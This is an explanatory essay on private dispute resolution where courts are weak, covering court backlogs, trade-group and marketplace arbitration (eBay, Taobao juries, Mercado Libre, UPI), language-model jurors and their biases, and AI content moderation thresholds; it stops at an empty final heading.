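# AI Systems as Arbitrators and Providers of Private Order Where Courts Are Weak

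## Private order and weak courts

Private order consists of rules, rulings and sanctions that someone other than the state supplies. Examples include a diamond exchange that expels members who default, an online marketplace that refunds a buyer over the seller's objection, and a village council that settles a boundary dispute. People have relied on such arrangements for centuries, often because the courts were slow, expensive, corrupt or far away. AI systems now sort complaints and draft rulings for a person to sign, and in a few places they make the ruling themselves.

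In the 1990s a graduate student in London earned extra money by buying handcrafted furniture in India and shipping it to interior designers in the United States. Each shipment tied up the money for the next semester's tuition. If a designer had refused to pay, the student could not have sued, because lawyers cost too much, the Indian courts were unfamiliar, and travelling to America for a lawsuit was not an option. The student spent the summer guarding the cargo instead, which used up much of the profit. The former student told the story around 2018 in the development consultancy DAI's *Can Online Dispute Resolution Change the Way Global MSMEs Do Business?* (MSMEs are micro, small and medium-sized enterprises).

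Suppose a buyer in that story had defaulted. Two thousand dollars' worth of chairs reach Boston, the designer writes back that the legs are cracked, and no money comes. Someone must already have made rules for who bears damage at sea, how long a buyer has to complain, and whether a cracked leg excuses all or part of the price. Someone has to decide what happened to these chairs and what the rules give each side. And someone has to carry out the ruling, here by moving money from an account in Boston to one in London. A state does all three through its legislature, judges and bailiffs, and people who live under working courts rarely notice that the jobs are separate. In private order, different parties often do them. A trade association may write the terms, an arbitrator may rule, and a payment company may hold the money.

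### How courts fail

Courts are weak when most people cannot use them to get a fair, enforced ruling in a reasonable time. Several different failings can cause this, and a country may have only one of them.

Delay is the easiest to count, and India publishes unusually detailed figures on it. The law minister told Parliament in July 2026 that 56.4 million cases were pending across all the country's courts, according to Telangana Today's *More than 5.64 Crore cases pending across Indian courts* (2026). The court-by-court counts in India's Ministry of Law and Justice's *Backlog of Pending Cases* (2025) add up to 53.1 million a year earlier. Some of these cases are very old: Bar and Bench's *26 cases pending in Supreme Court for 30+ years*, which covers another government reply from July 2026, puts 81,275 lower-court cases at more than thirty years. In the lower courts, where nearly all suits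 start, almost one case in three has waited longer than five years and one in ten longer than ten, as Data For India's *Judicial pendency in India* found in April 2026. (Bangladesh, with a far smaller population, had just over four million cases pending in its lower courts at the end of 2025, by its law minister's count in Prothom Alo's *Over 4 million cases pending in subordinate courts* (2026).)

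Only 23% of the cases in India's lower courts, roughly 11 million, are civil. The rest are criminal, and no private forum could take those over. The age of cases also varies widely between states, with more than half of those in Bihar over five years old, compared with 6% in Tripura.

Whether software can reduce the backlog depends partly on what causes it. In July 2025 India had 21,122 lower-court judges for 25,843 posts, by the ministry's count. But an analysis by the research group Daksh, cited by Data For India, found only a weak link between the number of judges and the rate at which courts clear cases. Most pending lower-court cases are at the stage of calling witnesses, where lawyers seek adjournments and witnesses fail to appear. A tool that drafts judgments quickly does not help a case that is waiting for a witness. India's government has also tried moving disputes to Lok Adalats,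 state-run settlement forums whose awards count as court decrees and cannot be appealed. These forums disposed of 104.5 million matters in 2024, about 87 million of which had never reached a court, but the backlog has kept growing.

Even where judges are honest and rulings are enforced, cost can keep people out of court. Henderson writes in *Artificial Intelligence, Probabilistic Dispute Resolution, and the Small-Claims Wasteland* (2024) that an hour of an American lawyer's time may cost more than a customer's whole claim is worth, and that where the contract forces the customer into arbitration, the fee can be several times what is at stake. The World Justice Project, which scores countries each year on the rule of law, ranked the United States 112th of 143 countries on how accessible and affordable its civil courts are, according to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's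 *U.S. drops to 112th out of 143 countries* (2025).

How far people must travel to court depends partly on how many court complexes there are. Bihar and Uttar Pradesh average two per district, while Andhra Pradesh averages fourteen. Some researchers blame the backlogs in Bihar and Uttar Pradesh partly on this shortage.

Corruption is harder to measure, since neither side of a bribe reports it. The nearest recent figure concerns political pressure. In its 2025 index, the World Justice Project found that civil justice had become less free from improper government influence in 67% of countries. Political pressure differs from bribery, but the two look much alike to the weaker party, and hiring more judges doesn't fix either problem.

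The student's problem was jurisdiction. *The Feasibility of Implementing Online Dispute Resolution* (Cupido, 2023), a doctoral thesis on African countries, gives the example of a South African company that sells goods online to an Australian customer. If the goods disappoint, it is unclear at the outset which country's law applies. DAI goes further, claiming that court judgments are not enforced across borders at all. That is too strong, because many countries recognise some foreign judgments by treaty or under their own law. But in a dispute over 2,000 dollars, a seller who must win in one country and then hire a second lawyer in another is in much the same position as one with no remedy.

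The number of people affected depends heavily on the definition. The World Justice Project has estimated that 5 billion people have unmet justice needs, the figure advocates quote most, but this includes people who lack identity papers or proof of title to their land and may have no dispute with anyone. Narrower counts are more relevant here. *Disparities, Vulnerability, and Harnessing Data for People-Centered Justice*, a 2023 World Justice Project report by Barba and Ponce, summarises surveys from more than a hundred countries. In half of them, at least 50% of people had an unmet civil or administrative need. In 70% of countries with the relevant data, at least 62% of those who had a legal problem and needed a forum to resolve it could not find one. In 40% of the countries, at least half of those who did reach a forum used an informal or alternative one. So private and semi-private justice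 is already the norm in much of the world. Public justice is also getting worse in many countries, with civil justice scores falling in 68% of those in the 2025 index.

### Private order before AI

The modern literature rests on three studies, and each is mostly about the third job, carrying out the ruling.

Lisa Bernstein's 1992 *Opting Out of the Legal System* describes the Diamond Dealers Club in New York. Members agree to bring trade disputes to the club's own arbitrators, and the club can fine or expel a member who goes to court instead. If conciliation fails, fellow dealers hear the case in private and decide it largely by trade custom, usually without written reasons. If a member then fails to pay, the club announces the default in its clubroom and notifies diamond exchanges in other countries. This ends the member's career, which depends on buying and selling stones on credit. New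 York had functioning courts, but the dealers avoided them because lawsuits were slow and public, and damages seldom covered a dealer's lost profit.

The traders in Avner Greif's 1989 and 1993 studies had less choice. They were Jewish merchants of the eleventh-century Mediterranean, known as the Maghribi traders, whose letters survived in a Cairo synagogue. A merchant had to send goods to an agent overseas who could steal them. Greif concluded from the letters that the traders formed a coalition whose members hired only one another as agents, and that an agent who cheated one merchant lost the business of all of them. The historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie disputed this in 2012, finding little evidence of collective boycotts in the letters and a good deal of evidence that the merchants also used courts. Greif defended his reading the same year.

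In 1990, Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast built a mathematical model of the medieval law merchant, the body of custom that traders applied among themselves. In the model, a private judge has no power to seize goods but keeps a list of traders who have not paid the damages he awarded. Before a deal, a trader can pay a small fee to ask whether the other side is on the list. Only a trader who asked can bring a complaint if the deal goes wrong, which gives everyone a reason to keep asking. Traders on the list find no partners at the next fair, so honest dealing can be the best policy even if the same two traders never meet again. The model's historical basis is less secure than its mathematics. Edwards and Ogilvie pointed out that the officials who judged disputes at the Champagne fairs, where the model is set, served the ruling counts and could seize goods.

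### What makes a loser pay

All three studies rest on the same calculation. Suppose a private judge orders a trader to pay J dollars but cannot force payment, and the group can only shut the trader out. Let v be what membership is worth to the trader each period, beyond what the trader could earn elsewhere. Let d be the discount factor, the value today of a dollar received one period from now. It is below 1 because people prefer money sooner and because the trade may not last.

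A trader who pays gives up J now and keeps v in the next period, worth d·v today, then v in the period after, worth d²·v today, and so on without end. That series adds up to d·v/(1−d). A trader who refuses keeps J and loses the whole series. Paying is the better choice only if

J ≤ d·v/(1−d)

If a membership is worth 50 dollars a month and d is 0.98, the trader will pay rulings of up to 2,450 dollars. If d is 0.8, the limit falls to 200. If d is purely the chance that the relationship survives another month, 0.98 means an expected 49 further months of trade and 0.8 means four. The student with 2,000 dollars of chairs at stake therefore collects from a designer whose d is 0.98 but gets nothing from one whose d is 0.8.

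The formula assumes that exclusion is certain. If word of a default reaches only half of the trader's future partners, the limit drops by half, from 2,450 to 1,225 dollars. The diamond clubs' notices and the law merchant's list help keep the limit high by informing more of those partners. If a defaulter can return under a new name without expense or effort, the limit is zero, which is a persistent problem online.

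The formula does not account for whether the ruling was right. A trader with a valuable membership complies with a wrong ruling as readily as a correct one, so a high compliance rate is poor evidence that a private forum is fair. Bad rulings eventually reduce compliance, because members who expect to lose cases they should win will value membership less. But this can take years, and members with nowhere else to trade may stay regardless.

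With escrow, a third party holds the money until it is settled who should get it, so payment does not depend on the losing side's compliance. Marketplaces that keep a buyer's payment until delivery rely on this. Had the designer put 1,800 of the 2,000 dollars in escrow, only 200 would have depended on willingness to pay, and even the designer with a discount factor of 0.8 would have paid that. However, both sides must trust the escrow holder, which needs its own reason to be honest.

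### Cheaper rulings

AI lowers the cost of the second job. Reading two accounts of a broken chair and writing a reasoned decision used to take hours of a trained person's time. Before today's language models existed, DAI hoped that technology would bring the price of resolving a dispute down from 1,000 dollars an hour to 1,000 dollars a case, or even 100. A private forum can usefully handle a dispute only if the sum at stake is small enough that the loser will pay, as explained above, and large enough that the claim is worth bringing. A claimant who has an even chance of winning and cannot recover the fee will ask for a ruling only if half the sum at stake exceeds that fee, so lower fees make smaller disputes worth bringing.

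| Fee for a ruling | Workable disputes if d = 0.98 | Workable disputes if d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 dollars | above 2,000, up to 2,450 | none |
| 100 dollars | above 200, up to 2,450 | none |
| 5 dollars | above 10, up to 2,450 | above 10, up to 200 |

The membership is again worth 50 dollars a month, and the fees are illustrative. Cheaper rulings make many small disputes worth bringing, but they do not help with a 3,000-dollar dispute in either column, because the price of a ruling was not the obstacle. Where a third party holds the money, the upper limit disappears for sums within the escrow, and cheap rulings are worth most in those cases. A company that offers cheap rulings but has no hold over money, accounts or reputation cannot enforce them.

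Quick and fair rulings may raise the limit a little by making membership more valuable. If v goes from 50 to 60 dollars, the limit at d = 0.8 goes from 200 to 240. But low fees also invite false claims, so a forum's error rate matters more as its fee falls. Someone with an invented 100-dollar complaint and a one-in-ten chance of fooling the forum would win 10 dollars on average, so they would expect to lose money by filing if the fee were 100 dollars but make money if it were 5.

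### Who or what decides

Private forums differ in whether they can bind the parties to an outcome. In arbitration, the parties agree to be bound by a third party's ruling, called an award, though a court can still annul it, usually for a fault in procedure. In mediation, the third party helps the two sides reach their own agreement but cannot impose one. A chatbot that proposes splitting a disputed cost is therefore mediating, even if it sounds confident, unless the parties agreed beforehand to accept its answer.

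Online dispute resolution spans both. Cupido defines it as a process that runs largely through online systems or other technology, so a person, a fixed rule or an AI model could make the decision. Most of its development, and most research on it, has taken place in rich countries. Cupido compares South Africa, Nigeria and Kenya and concludes that the method is feasible there with simpler technology and for more than commercial disputes. This conclusion concerns legal and technical readiness and does not come from testing a running service. The law can also be an obstacle. When DAI wrote, Indonesian arbitration law still required the parties to appear in person.

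Systems vary in how much the software decides. At the low end is a fixed rule, such as refunding the buyer if the seller has entered no tracking number after ten days. No model is involved, and anyone can check the result against the rule, but the rule takes no account of facts it does not mention. Next come systems that help the parties or the human decision-maker by sorting claims, summarising evidence or suggesting how to restate a demand, but do not propose an outcome. DAI described a staged design of this sort, in which software first prompts the two sides to reformulate their positions. If that fails, the dispute goes to mediation and finally to human arbitrators in virtual courtrooms. Most disputes were expected to end at the first stage.

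In a more automated arrangement, a model drafts the ruling and a person signs it. The person has formal authority, but whether they actually decide depends on how many drafts they must clear in an hour and on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal even when it is wrong. The parties learn little from a promise of human review unless the operator (the company or body that runs the system) also publishes how often reviewers depart from the draft.

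In the most automated systems, the model's output is the ruling. Some operators allow an appeal to a human, but this protects only people who know about it and have time to use it. Henderson proposes having no appeal. The parties would agree in advance to use a platform with a known margin of error and accept its mistakes in exchange for low cost and finality. This is attractive for claims that would otherwise go unresolved, since a forum that is right nine times in ten is better than one nobody can afford. But someone would have to measure the error on similar disputes, which is hard when nobody knows the right answers. An average also doesn't show which side the mistakes hurt. A forum that errs in 10% of cases, always in favour of a bank that brings thousands of them, has the same published margin as one whose errors are split evenly between the parties. If the ruling automatically releases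 money from escrow, the bank gets the money before anyone has read the decision.

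## How marketplaces and payment systems settle disputes between users

Online marketplaces and payment networks run some of the busiest private forums for settling disputes. Most of the disputes concern small sums between strangers, and the operator can usually move the money itself. Software handles most of them, largely by applying fixed rules. Trained models are mostly used to give advice, and language models have so far been used more to help people file complaints than to decide them.

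### One claim from start to finish

When a buyer on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site in China, pays for an item that never arrives, the seller does not yet have the money. The payment service Alipay holds it in escrow for up to 15 days, according to *You Be the Judge*, an extract from the political economist Lizhi Liu's book *From Click to Boom*. eBay instead takes money back after the sale. *Expanding Access to Remedies through E-Court Initiatives* (Schmitz 2019) describes how PayPal, then eBay's payment provider, could set aside a seller's funds to cover a refund. Both systems follow fixed rules, but escrow protects buyers better because a dishonest seller who has already been paid can empty the account before the buyer complains.

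A buyer waiting for a parcel may start to worry after three or four days. Colin Rule (2017), in *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System*, recalls that eBay could then tell the buyer that parcels from that seller's location took seven days on average, which ended many of these worries. Rule joined eBay in 2003 as its first full-time employee working on disputes.

Under the terms Schmitz describes, a buyer whose item had not arrived had thirty days after the latest estimated delivery date to file a complaint. eBay had buyers choose reasons from a set of forms rather than write the first message themselves. Software turned their choices into a message without threats or insults, because eBay had found in its data that the first message usually set the tone for the rest. Sellers could write freely, since they had a reputation to protect and so more reason to be polite.

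The seller then had three business days to respond. At this stage, Mercado Libre, the most visited shopping site in Brazil, lets sellers send a tracking number, add proof of shipping, promise a date, refund the buyer or open mediation, according to its developer documentation. These steps have time limits, and some are mandatory. If the tracking record shows that the lamp never left the warehouse, the system can order a refund by a fixed rule. The case is harder if the record shows the lamp as delivered but the buyer insists that nothing came. The courier may have gone to the wrong door, or the buyer may be lying, and a rule based on tracking numbers can't distinguish the two cases.

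A buyer who got no adequate answer from the seller could ask eBay for a ruling, and eBay would assign a neutral third party to consider the facts. Trained models can help with such rulings. *E-Commerce Dispute Resolution Prediction* (2021) describes a model that predicts the outcome from the claim, the transaction, both parties' histories and their messages, though a human arbitrator still decides. A model trained on past rulings also learns any tendency the arbitrators had to favor one party.

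About 90% of disputes on eBay and PayPal ended without human involvement, according to PYMNTS's *A People's Court For Cyber Disputes*. That figure appears to cover every dispute that entered the system, including those that buyer and seller settled between themselves with the software's help, so software could have decided a much smaller share of contested cases.

When the buyer wins, the refund comes out of the held money. The dispute may also hurt the seller's account. Mercado Libre, for example, warns sellers on its help page *What happens if I cannot reach an agreement with the buyer?* that a complaint can affect their reputation, depending on the reason for it.

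The loser may be able to appeal, but an appeal doesn't always lead to a review of the case. In eBay's process for buyers who fail to pay, for example, the seller reports the unpaid item, the buyer has seven days to respond, and the seller can then give the buyer a strike. Too many strikes too quickly lead to suspension. Software runs all of this, and it automatically cancels the strike when a buyer appeals for the first time, without telling the buyer that it does so for everyone. Staff read only second appeals. Since 98% of appeals were first ones, millions of cases left staff only a few thousand appeals a year to read. This kept costs down, but the success rate of these appeals doesn't show how many strikes were wrong.

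### eBay, Taobao and Mercado Libre

In March 1999 eBay put a link on its site to a dispute service run by Ethan Katsh, a professor at the University of Massachusetts. The service received about 200 disputes in two weeks, Katsh recalls in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The Evolution of ODR (video extract)*. The pilot grew into a company, SquareTrade, whose mediators resolved several million eBay disputes over user ratings. eBay brought the work in-house in 2003 and eventually handled more than 60 million disputes a year, a figure still quoted though it is over ten years old. About 1% of purchases caused a problem, and the average dispute was over 100 dollars.

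At 60 million disputes a year, a staff of 1,000 mediators would each have had 60,000 cases, or about 240 every working day. Charging users would not have worked either, because few people will pay 30 dollars to settle a 50-dollar dispute. eBay therefore paid for the system, and its own analysis found that the reduction in customer service calls and the increase in trading more than covered the cost.

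On Taobao, a buyer and seller who cannot agree can ask an employee to rule or, since 2012, put the case to a jury of other users. Taobao picks 13 jurors at random from 4 million volunteers who have good credit ratings and registered more than a year ago. The jurors see photos, delivery receipts and chat logs without names. They cannot talk to the parties or to one another, and they have 48 hours to vote. A simple majority decides the case. The main site used juries widely by 2020, and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, now uses them often. A former employee who designed the system told Liu that Taobao created it mainly because the disputes were complex, more than because there were many of them.

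By Liu's count, 1.72 million Taobao jurors have decided 16 million cases and cast more than 100 million votes. That is a little over six votes a case, about half a panel, so either many jurors do not vote or the totals cover different periods. Jurors are unpaid and may take up to 40 cases a day, so some may vote carelessly. The losing party can ask Taobao's staff to re-examine the case.

Taobao can enforce a ruling by freezing the disputed payment, taking money from the seller's deposit, lowering a user's rating or barring the user from the site. A linked credit score, Sesame Credit, makes exclusion a heavier penalty, because users with high scores get larger loans and can book hotels without a deposit.

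Alibaba also uses its Qwen language models on Xianyu. Xianyu's president, Ding Jian, said in November 2025 that the models were used to match buyers with goods (Fan, 2025, *Alibaba's secondhand goods platform employs AI*). The published attempts to have language models rule on disputes in place of user juries are experiments.

On Mercado Libre, a buyer and seller first try to settle a claim themselves, and it moves to mediation if they cannot agree. A company representative can then impose the outcome, so the process ends more like an arbitration. Mercado Libre's payment arm, Mercado Pago, offers buyers a guarantee called *Protected Purchase*. Under its Mexican terms, a buyer who asks for cover waives legal action against both companies over that purchase, even if the companies refuse the refund, and gives up the right to dispute the charge with the card issuer. A Mexican court might not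 uphold the waiver, but a buyer who believes it is binding may never sue.

### Payment networks

India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI) moves money between bank accounts by phone. It carried more than 750 million payments a day by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *India's payments chief says AI will drive UPI* (2026). Even if only one payment in ten thousand went wrong, that would make more than 75,000 problems a day. In a typical case, the money leaves the payer's account but never reaches the recipient. UPI holds nothing in escrow, so it depends on its power over the banks to settle disputes.

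The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which operates the UPI payment network, sets deadlines for resolving failed payments. Under its *Harmonisation of Turn Around Time(TAT) and customer compensation for failed transaction*, a payment between two people must reach the recipient or be returned to the payer by the day after the transaction. After that the customer is due 100 rupees a day, so money that arrives three days after the transaction brings 200 rupees in compensation. For payments to merchants the limit is five days. If the receiving bank cannot credit the money and fails to return it in time, NPCI debits that bank and credits the payer's bank. These rules, which follow an order from India's central bank, were still in force in October 2026, according to *UPI payment failed but money deducted?* (Rao, 2026).

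The payer's bank can also file a chargeback, a demand that the receiving bank return the money. It could do this on the day of the payment, before the receiving bank had checked its books. When some receiving banks tried to return the money, the system rejected the return because a chargeback was already open, then closed the chargeback against them with a penalty. NPCI's *Auto acceptance & rejection of chargeback basis the TCC & Returns* (2025) changed this from 15 February 2025 for chargebacks that banks file in bulk or through a shared interface. Software now checks what the receiving bank has recorded by the next settlement cycle. If the bank has confirmed that the customer got the money, the software rejects the chargeback. If the bank has returned the money, the software settles the chargeback in the payer's favour. The software applies a fixed rule and uses no trained model. Its accuracy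 depends on the records of the receiving bank, which has a stake in the outcome.

NPCI also capped chargebacks at ten per account and five per pair of payer and payee, presumably to stop abuse. The cap applies equally to people who repeatedly file false claims and to honest customers who have had several bad transactions. NPCI lifted it for fraud in March 2025, and in June it let banks resubmit chargebacks they consider genuine without asking NPCI first, according to TaxGuru, a site that reproduces the circular. The software checks these resubmissions only for duplicates.

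NPCI started a pilot of UPI Help, an assistant built on a language model, in October 2025. It answers questions, logs complaints and gives the payer's bank extra data on disputed payments, according to Paytm's *NPCI Introduces 'UPI HELP' for Unified Mandate Management and Service Complaint Tracking* (2025). The bank decides the dispute. By June 2026 the underlying model, FiMI, was serving more than a million users.

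UPI's automatic rules don't help the buyer of the lamp, whose payment went through. They settle whether money arrived, and they provide no compensation for fraud or for money sent to the wrong person. Mobile money in Africa has the same gap. A customer of Kenya's M-Pesa who mistypes a number can ask the operator, Safaricom, to reverse the transfer, but is unlikely to get the money back once the recipient has withdrawn it. Jumia, a marketplace in several African countries, has long offered payment on delivery, which protects a buyer against a missing parcel without any ruling. The seller takes on the risk instead, and pays for the wasted trip if the buyer refuses the goods. Published figures on how African platforms rule on disputes are scarce.

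### Do platforms stand in for courts?

Liu's book makes the fullest argument that private platforms can stand in for weak courts. *From click to boom*, the dissertation that preceded it, starts from the problem that markets in developing countries need reliable contract enforcement, but political obstacles often stop governments from providing it. The Asian Review of Books' *From Click to Boom* explains that in China, a truly reliable judiciary could weaken the Communist Party's authority. Liu's answer is "institutional outsourcing", in which the state left enforcement, fraud detection and dispute resolution in online trade to private platforms, and for a long time tolerated, endorsed and even partnered with them. Buyers could then trust distant strangers, and the market grew to 800 million users and nearly half of the world's online retail sales. In Liu's view, the boom happened partly because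 government institutions were weak.

Liu's interviews and institutional detail strongly support the claim that Taobao does much of a court's work. The claim that weak courts caused this is harder to support, because eBay built its system in the United States, where courts enforce contracts. The average dispute, at 100 dollars, is too small for a court almost anywhere, so platforms have a reason to settle such disputes themselves even where courts are strong.

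Brazil is harder to explain by the theory that platforms settle disputes because courts are weak. Salomão, Leme and colleagues (2023) report in *Plataformas de E-commerce no Brasil* that consumers filed more than 3 million lawsuits in state courts in 2021, and that more than 1.6 million new consumer cases reached the small-claims courts. The ten largest shopping platforms all take complaints about purchases, and Salomão and colleagues say that platforms set up dispute centres partly to keep customers from suing. If so, the platforms were responding to courts that consumers did use. Platforms build dispute systems both where people sue often and where they can't, so the existence of such a system is weak evidence about the local courts.

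A different objection is that online trade grows wherever parcels and payments move easily, whatever the courts do. Some of the best evidence for this comes from *Connecting the Countryside via E-Commerce* (Couture, Faber, Gu and Liu, 2021), a randomised trial of a programme that brought online shopping to Chinese villages. A minority of households gained, mainly because the programme overcame logistical barriers. But Taobao's dispute system already covered the whole country, so the trial showed that delivery matters once private rules exist, not what would happen without them.

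Payments are also hard to separate from private order, because Alipay's escrow is both a payment service and a means of enforcing contracts. A better test would vary enforcement while keeping couriers, payment apps and courts the same, and Liu's account of the market for seeds comes close. Alipay held a buyer's money for at most 15 days, which is long enough to inspect a lamp but not to find out whether a rose seed is genuine. Counterfeits became widespread and the market collapsed. This is one rule designer's account, and other things may also have gone wrong. Still, seeds travelled through the same post as other goods, which suggests that in this market the courts did not step in after the escrow expired.

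Taobao still needs the state. It ties accounts to national identity numbers, which makes it harder for a banned seller to come back. Sellers get around this by opening stores with someone else's identity, and Taobao can do little about it offline without the police. A country copying the system would therefore need reliable identity records and parcel tracking, and a company that can hold payments in escrow. It could do without fast courts for small sales, but sellers could still cheat on anything whose defects appear only after the escrow ends.

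### Who bears the mistakes

Nobody knows the right answers to millions of marketplace disputes, so the closest available test of an AI arbitrator is whether it agrees with a human jury. *CyberJurors* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 6,000 real cases from an e-commerce platform where 17 users vote on each dispute. Sellers won 62.6% of the cases. The paper measures how often language models, given the evidence, pick the same winner as the jury.

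The best single model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with the jury in 63.5% of cases, barely better than a rule that the seller always wins. The researchers' own system agreed in 72.9%. It has 17 copies of a smaller model with different personas work through the evidence in stages, consult past cases, discuss and vote. It uses about 620,000 tokens (word fragments) per case, compared with about 29,000 for a single AI juror that follows the same stages and agrees with the jury 67% of the time.

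The published figures also make it possible to work out which side loses when a model disagrees with the jury. Let s be the share of seller-won cases in which the model agreed with the jury, and b the share of buyer-won cases. If the test cases had the same mix as the full set, overall agreement is 0.626s + 0.374b. Sun and colleagues also publish the plain average of s and b, (s + b)/2. Two equations with two unknowns give these results:

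| Method | Overall agreement | Cases the jury gave to sellers | Cases the jury gave to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller always wins | 63% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 63% | 48% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64% | 53% | 82% |
| Simulated jury of 17 | 73% | 82% | 58% |

The single models lean heavily towards buyers. A platform that replaced its jurors with GPT-5.2-Chat would reverse about half of the sellers' wins. The simulated jury leans towards sellers and would rule against about four in ten of the buyers who had won. An operator could therefore shift large sums between buyers and sellers through a choice of software that looks purely technical. The models date from around the end of 2025, and stronger ones have come out since, so the exact numbers will have changed. The human jury is not always right either. The simulated jury agreed with it more than 80% of the time when the human vote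 was lopsided, so some of the disagreement comes from cases that also divided people.

Sellers won 62.6% of cases, but this does not show that the human jurors were biased. Sellers may refund buyers early when they expect to lose, which would leave the jury with the stronger seller cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that professional sellers know the rules better and keep more verifiable evidence. Buyers submitted more than twice as much evidence as sellers, but submitting more did not help them win.

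Buyers and sellers also cheat. On eBay, some sellers completed a sale and then reported it as cancelled to get their fees back, until eBay began asking the buyer to confirm. Some car buyers admitted that the car was as described but threatened a bad review unless the seller added something extra. Sellers often gave in, because a bad review could cost them more than a thousand dollars in lost sales. On Taobao, sellers buy fake reviews, and the people who write them get better at imitating real customers as detection improves.

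A platform has a financial interest in how disputes are settled, and its bias can change direction when users gain or lose alternatives, even if its rules stay the same. Suppose a hypothetical platform keeps 10% of each sale. A buyer who spends 300 dollars a year is worth 30 dollars a year to it, and a seller with 40,000 dollars in annual sales is worth 4,000. If losing a dispute makes the buyer 20 percentage points more likely to leave, a ruling against the buyer costs the platform an expected 6 dollars a year. If the seller has nowhere else to go and becomes only 0.1 points more likely to leave, a ruling against the seller costs 4 dollars, so the platform does slightly better by refunding the buyer. If a rival site opens and losing would make the seller 1 point more likely to leave, that cost rises to 40 dollars, and the platform does better by ruling for the seller.

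There is little public evidence on actual bias. Sellers complained in 2015 that eBay sided with buyers over damaged parcels, according to the trade news site EcommerceBytes, but sellers who lose disputes can be expected to complain. Colin Rule joined eBay thinking it could be a credible mediator because it was neither buyer nor seller. He concluded that users rarely see it as impartial, since it also sets their fees and can suspend their accounts.

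eBay tried sending disputed reviews of car sales to three independent providers. They took cases in rotation, so that no seller could pick the friendliest one, and judged each review against four published guidelines. If a provider found a review unjustified, eBay stopped counting it in the seller's score but left it visible with a note. The complainant, usually the seller, paid 130 dollars per case, which covered the cost and discouraged repeated filing. A car dealer with a thousand dollars at stake can afford that, but the fee would have exceeded the sum at stake in the average eBay dispute.

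## How platforms judge their own users

When Facebook takes down a post or a delivery app closes a courier's account, the company is one of the two sides in the dispute, whereas a marketplace that rules between a buyer and a seller is at least a third party. The company wrote the rule, found the breach through its software or staff, imposed the penalty, and hears the first appeal.

In 2025 Facebook removed a nude by a Czech art photographer, although both nipples were blurred as Meta's rules require. In December the photographer complained to Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin body that reviews such decisions for users in the European Union. Its staff found that the photo was within the rules and recommended restoring it for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026. The Centre describes the case in its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026). The photographer was unusually lucky,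 because platforms seldom send the Centre the material it needs for a review.

### From rule to sanction

Platforms almost always apply their own rules when they judge users. In the first half of 2025, they based 99% of their moderation decisions in the EU on their terms and conditions rather than the law, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

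Software checks posts against these rules. The older kind of model, a classifier, learns from thousands of labelled examples and gives each post a score for one category, such as nudity. A language model can take the written policy as input along with the post, so a company can change what it enforces by rewriting the policy. The system acts alone on posts above a certain score, and doubtful posts traditionally go to a human reviewer.

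Meta is handing much of the reviewers' work to language models. In May 2025 it said these models did better than people in some policy areas and that it was using them to clear harmless posts from the review queue, according to the American public radio station WYSU (2025). Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Meta announced it would rely less on the outside firms that supply its moderators. By June language models had replaced human reviewers for half of all review requests. Meta planned to have AI do 90% of moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of the year, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026).

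Meta described how it uses AI to moderate content in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). It compares each model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and lets the model take the lead only where it has beaten the existing methods in every test. People still write the rules, and they make the final decision when a user appeals an account closure. Meta gives no such assurance for appeals over a single post.

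The models found more than twice as much sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. However, Dobler (2026) reported in *Meta-Beschäftigte werfen der KI-Moderation falsche Löschungen vor* that some Meta employees blame AI moderation for wrongful deletions. Both accounts can be true, because a model may be better than people at spotting solicitation and still delete harmless posts where context matters more, such as satire.

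TikTok said in 2025 that automation took down more than 85% of the content it removed for breaking its rules, but that figure does not separate language models from older classifiers. The German organisation HateAid, which supports victims of online abuse, reported 301 criminal posts to five large platforms between April 2024 and July 2025 and filed 134 internal complaints. Handling times were very regular, for example exactly 30 minutes at TikTok. This suggests that software was making the decisions, although the platforms did not disclose this, which EU law requires them to do.

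Sanctions range from showing a post to fewer people to closing the account, which often happens after several strikes. One wrong decision can have large consequences. TikTok suspended a Romanian user's account for hate speech, but the Dublin reviewers saw the post behind the suspension and found that it degraded nobody. TikTok accepted their ruling, which included removing the strike.

### Setting the threshold

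Suppose a platform receives a million posts a day, of which 10,000 break a rule. The company must choose how high a post's score has to be before the software removes it. Any company that uses an imperfect model faces a similar choice.

| Score needed for removal | Violations removed | Violations missed | Innocent posts removed | Share of removals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,000 | 1,000 | 19,800 | 69% |
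| Middle | 7,000 | 3,000 | 4,950 | 41% |
| High | 4,000 | 6,000 | 495 | 11% |

At the low threshold, the model wrongly flags only 2% of innocent posts. Most removals are still mistakes, because innocent posts outnumber violations by 99 to 1. Raising the threshold protects innocent users but lets more violations through. Only a better model reduces both errors at once, and Meta reports reducing both for solicitation.

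The best setting depends on how much each error costs. Let p be the probability that an account belongs to a scammer, W the loss if the platform closes an honest account, and M the loss if it leaves a scammer's account open. Closing the account costs (1 − p)W on average, and leaving it open costs pM. Closing is the cheaper choice when

p > W/(W + M)

Suppose closing an honest seller's account costs the seller 900 dollars and the platform 10 dollars in fees, while leaving a scammer's account open costs victims 100 dollars and the platform 40. If the platform counts everyone's losses, a wrongful closure (W) costs 910 dollars and a missed scammer (M) costs 140, so it should close an account only if it is at least 87% sure the seller is a scammer. If it counts only its own losses, W is 10 and M is 40, and the threshold falls to 20%. A platform that follows its own interest would therefore close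 accounts with a 30% chance of being fraudulent, even though seven in ten of those sellers are honest.

The same incentive can make a platform too lenient. If scammers pay it for advertising and their victims cannot claim against it, M shrinks and the threshold rises. Of more than 1,000 reported scam posts that platforms had left online, 86% broke the platforms' own rules, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). The figure covers only posts that people chose to contest, not all reported scams.

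### Notice and appeal

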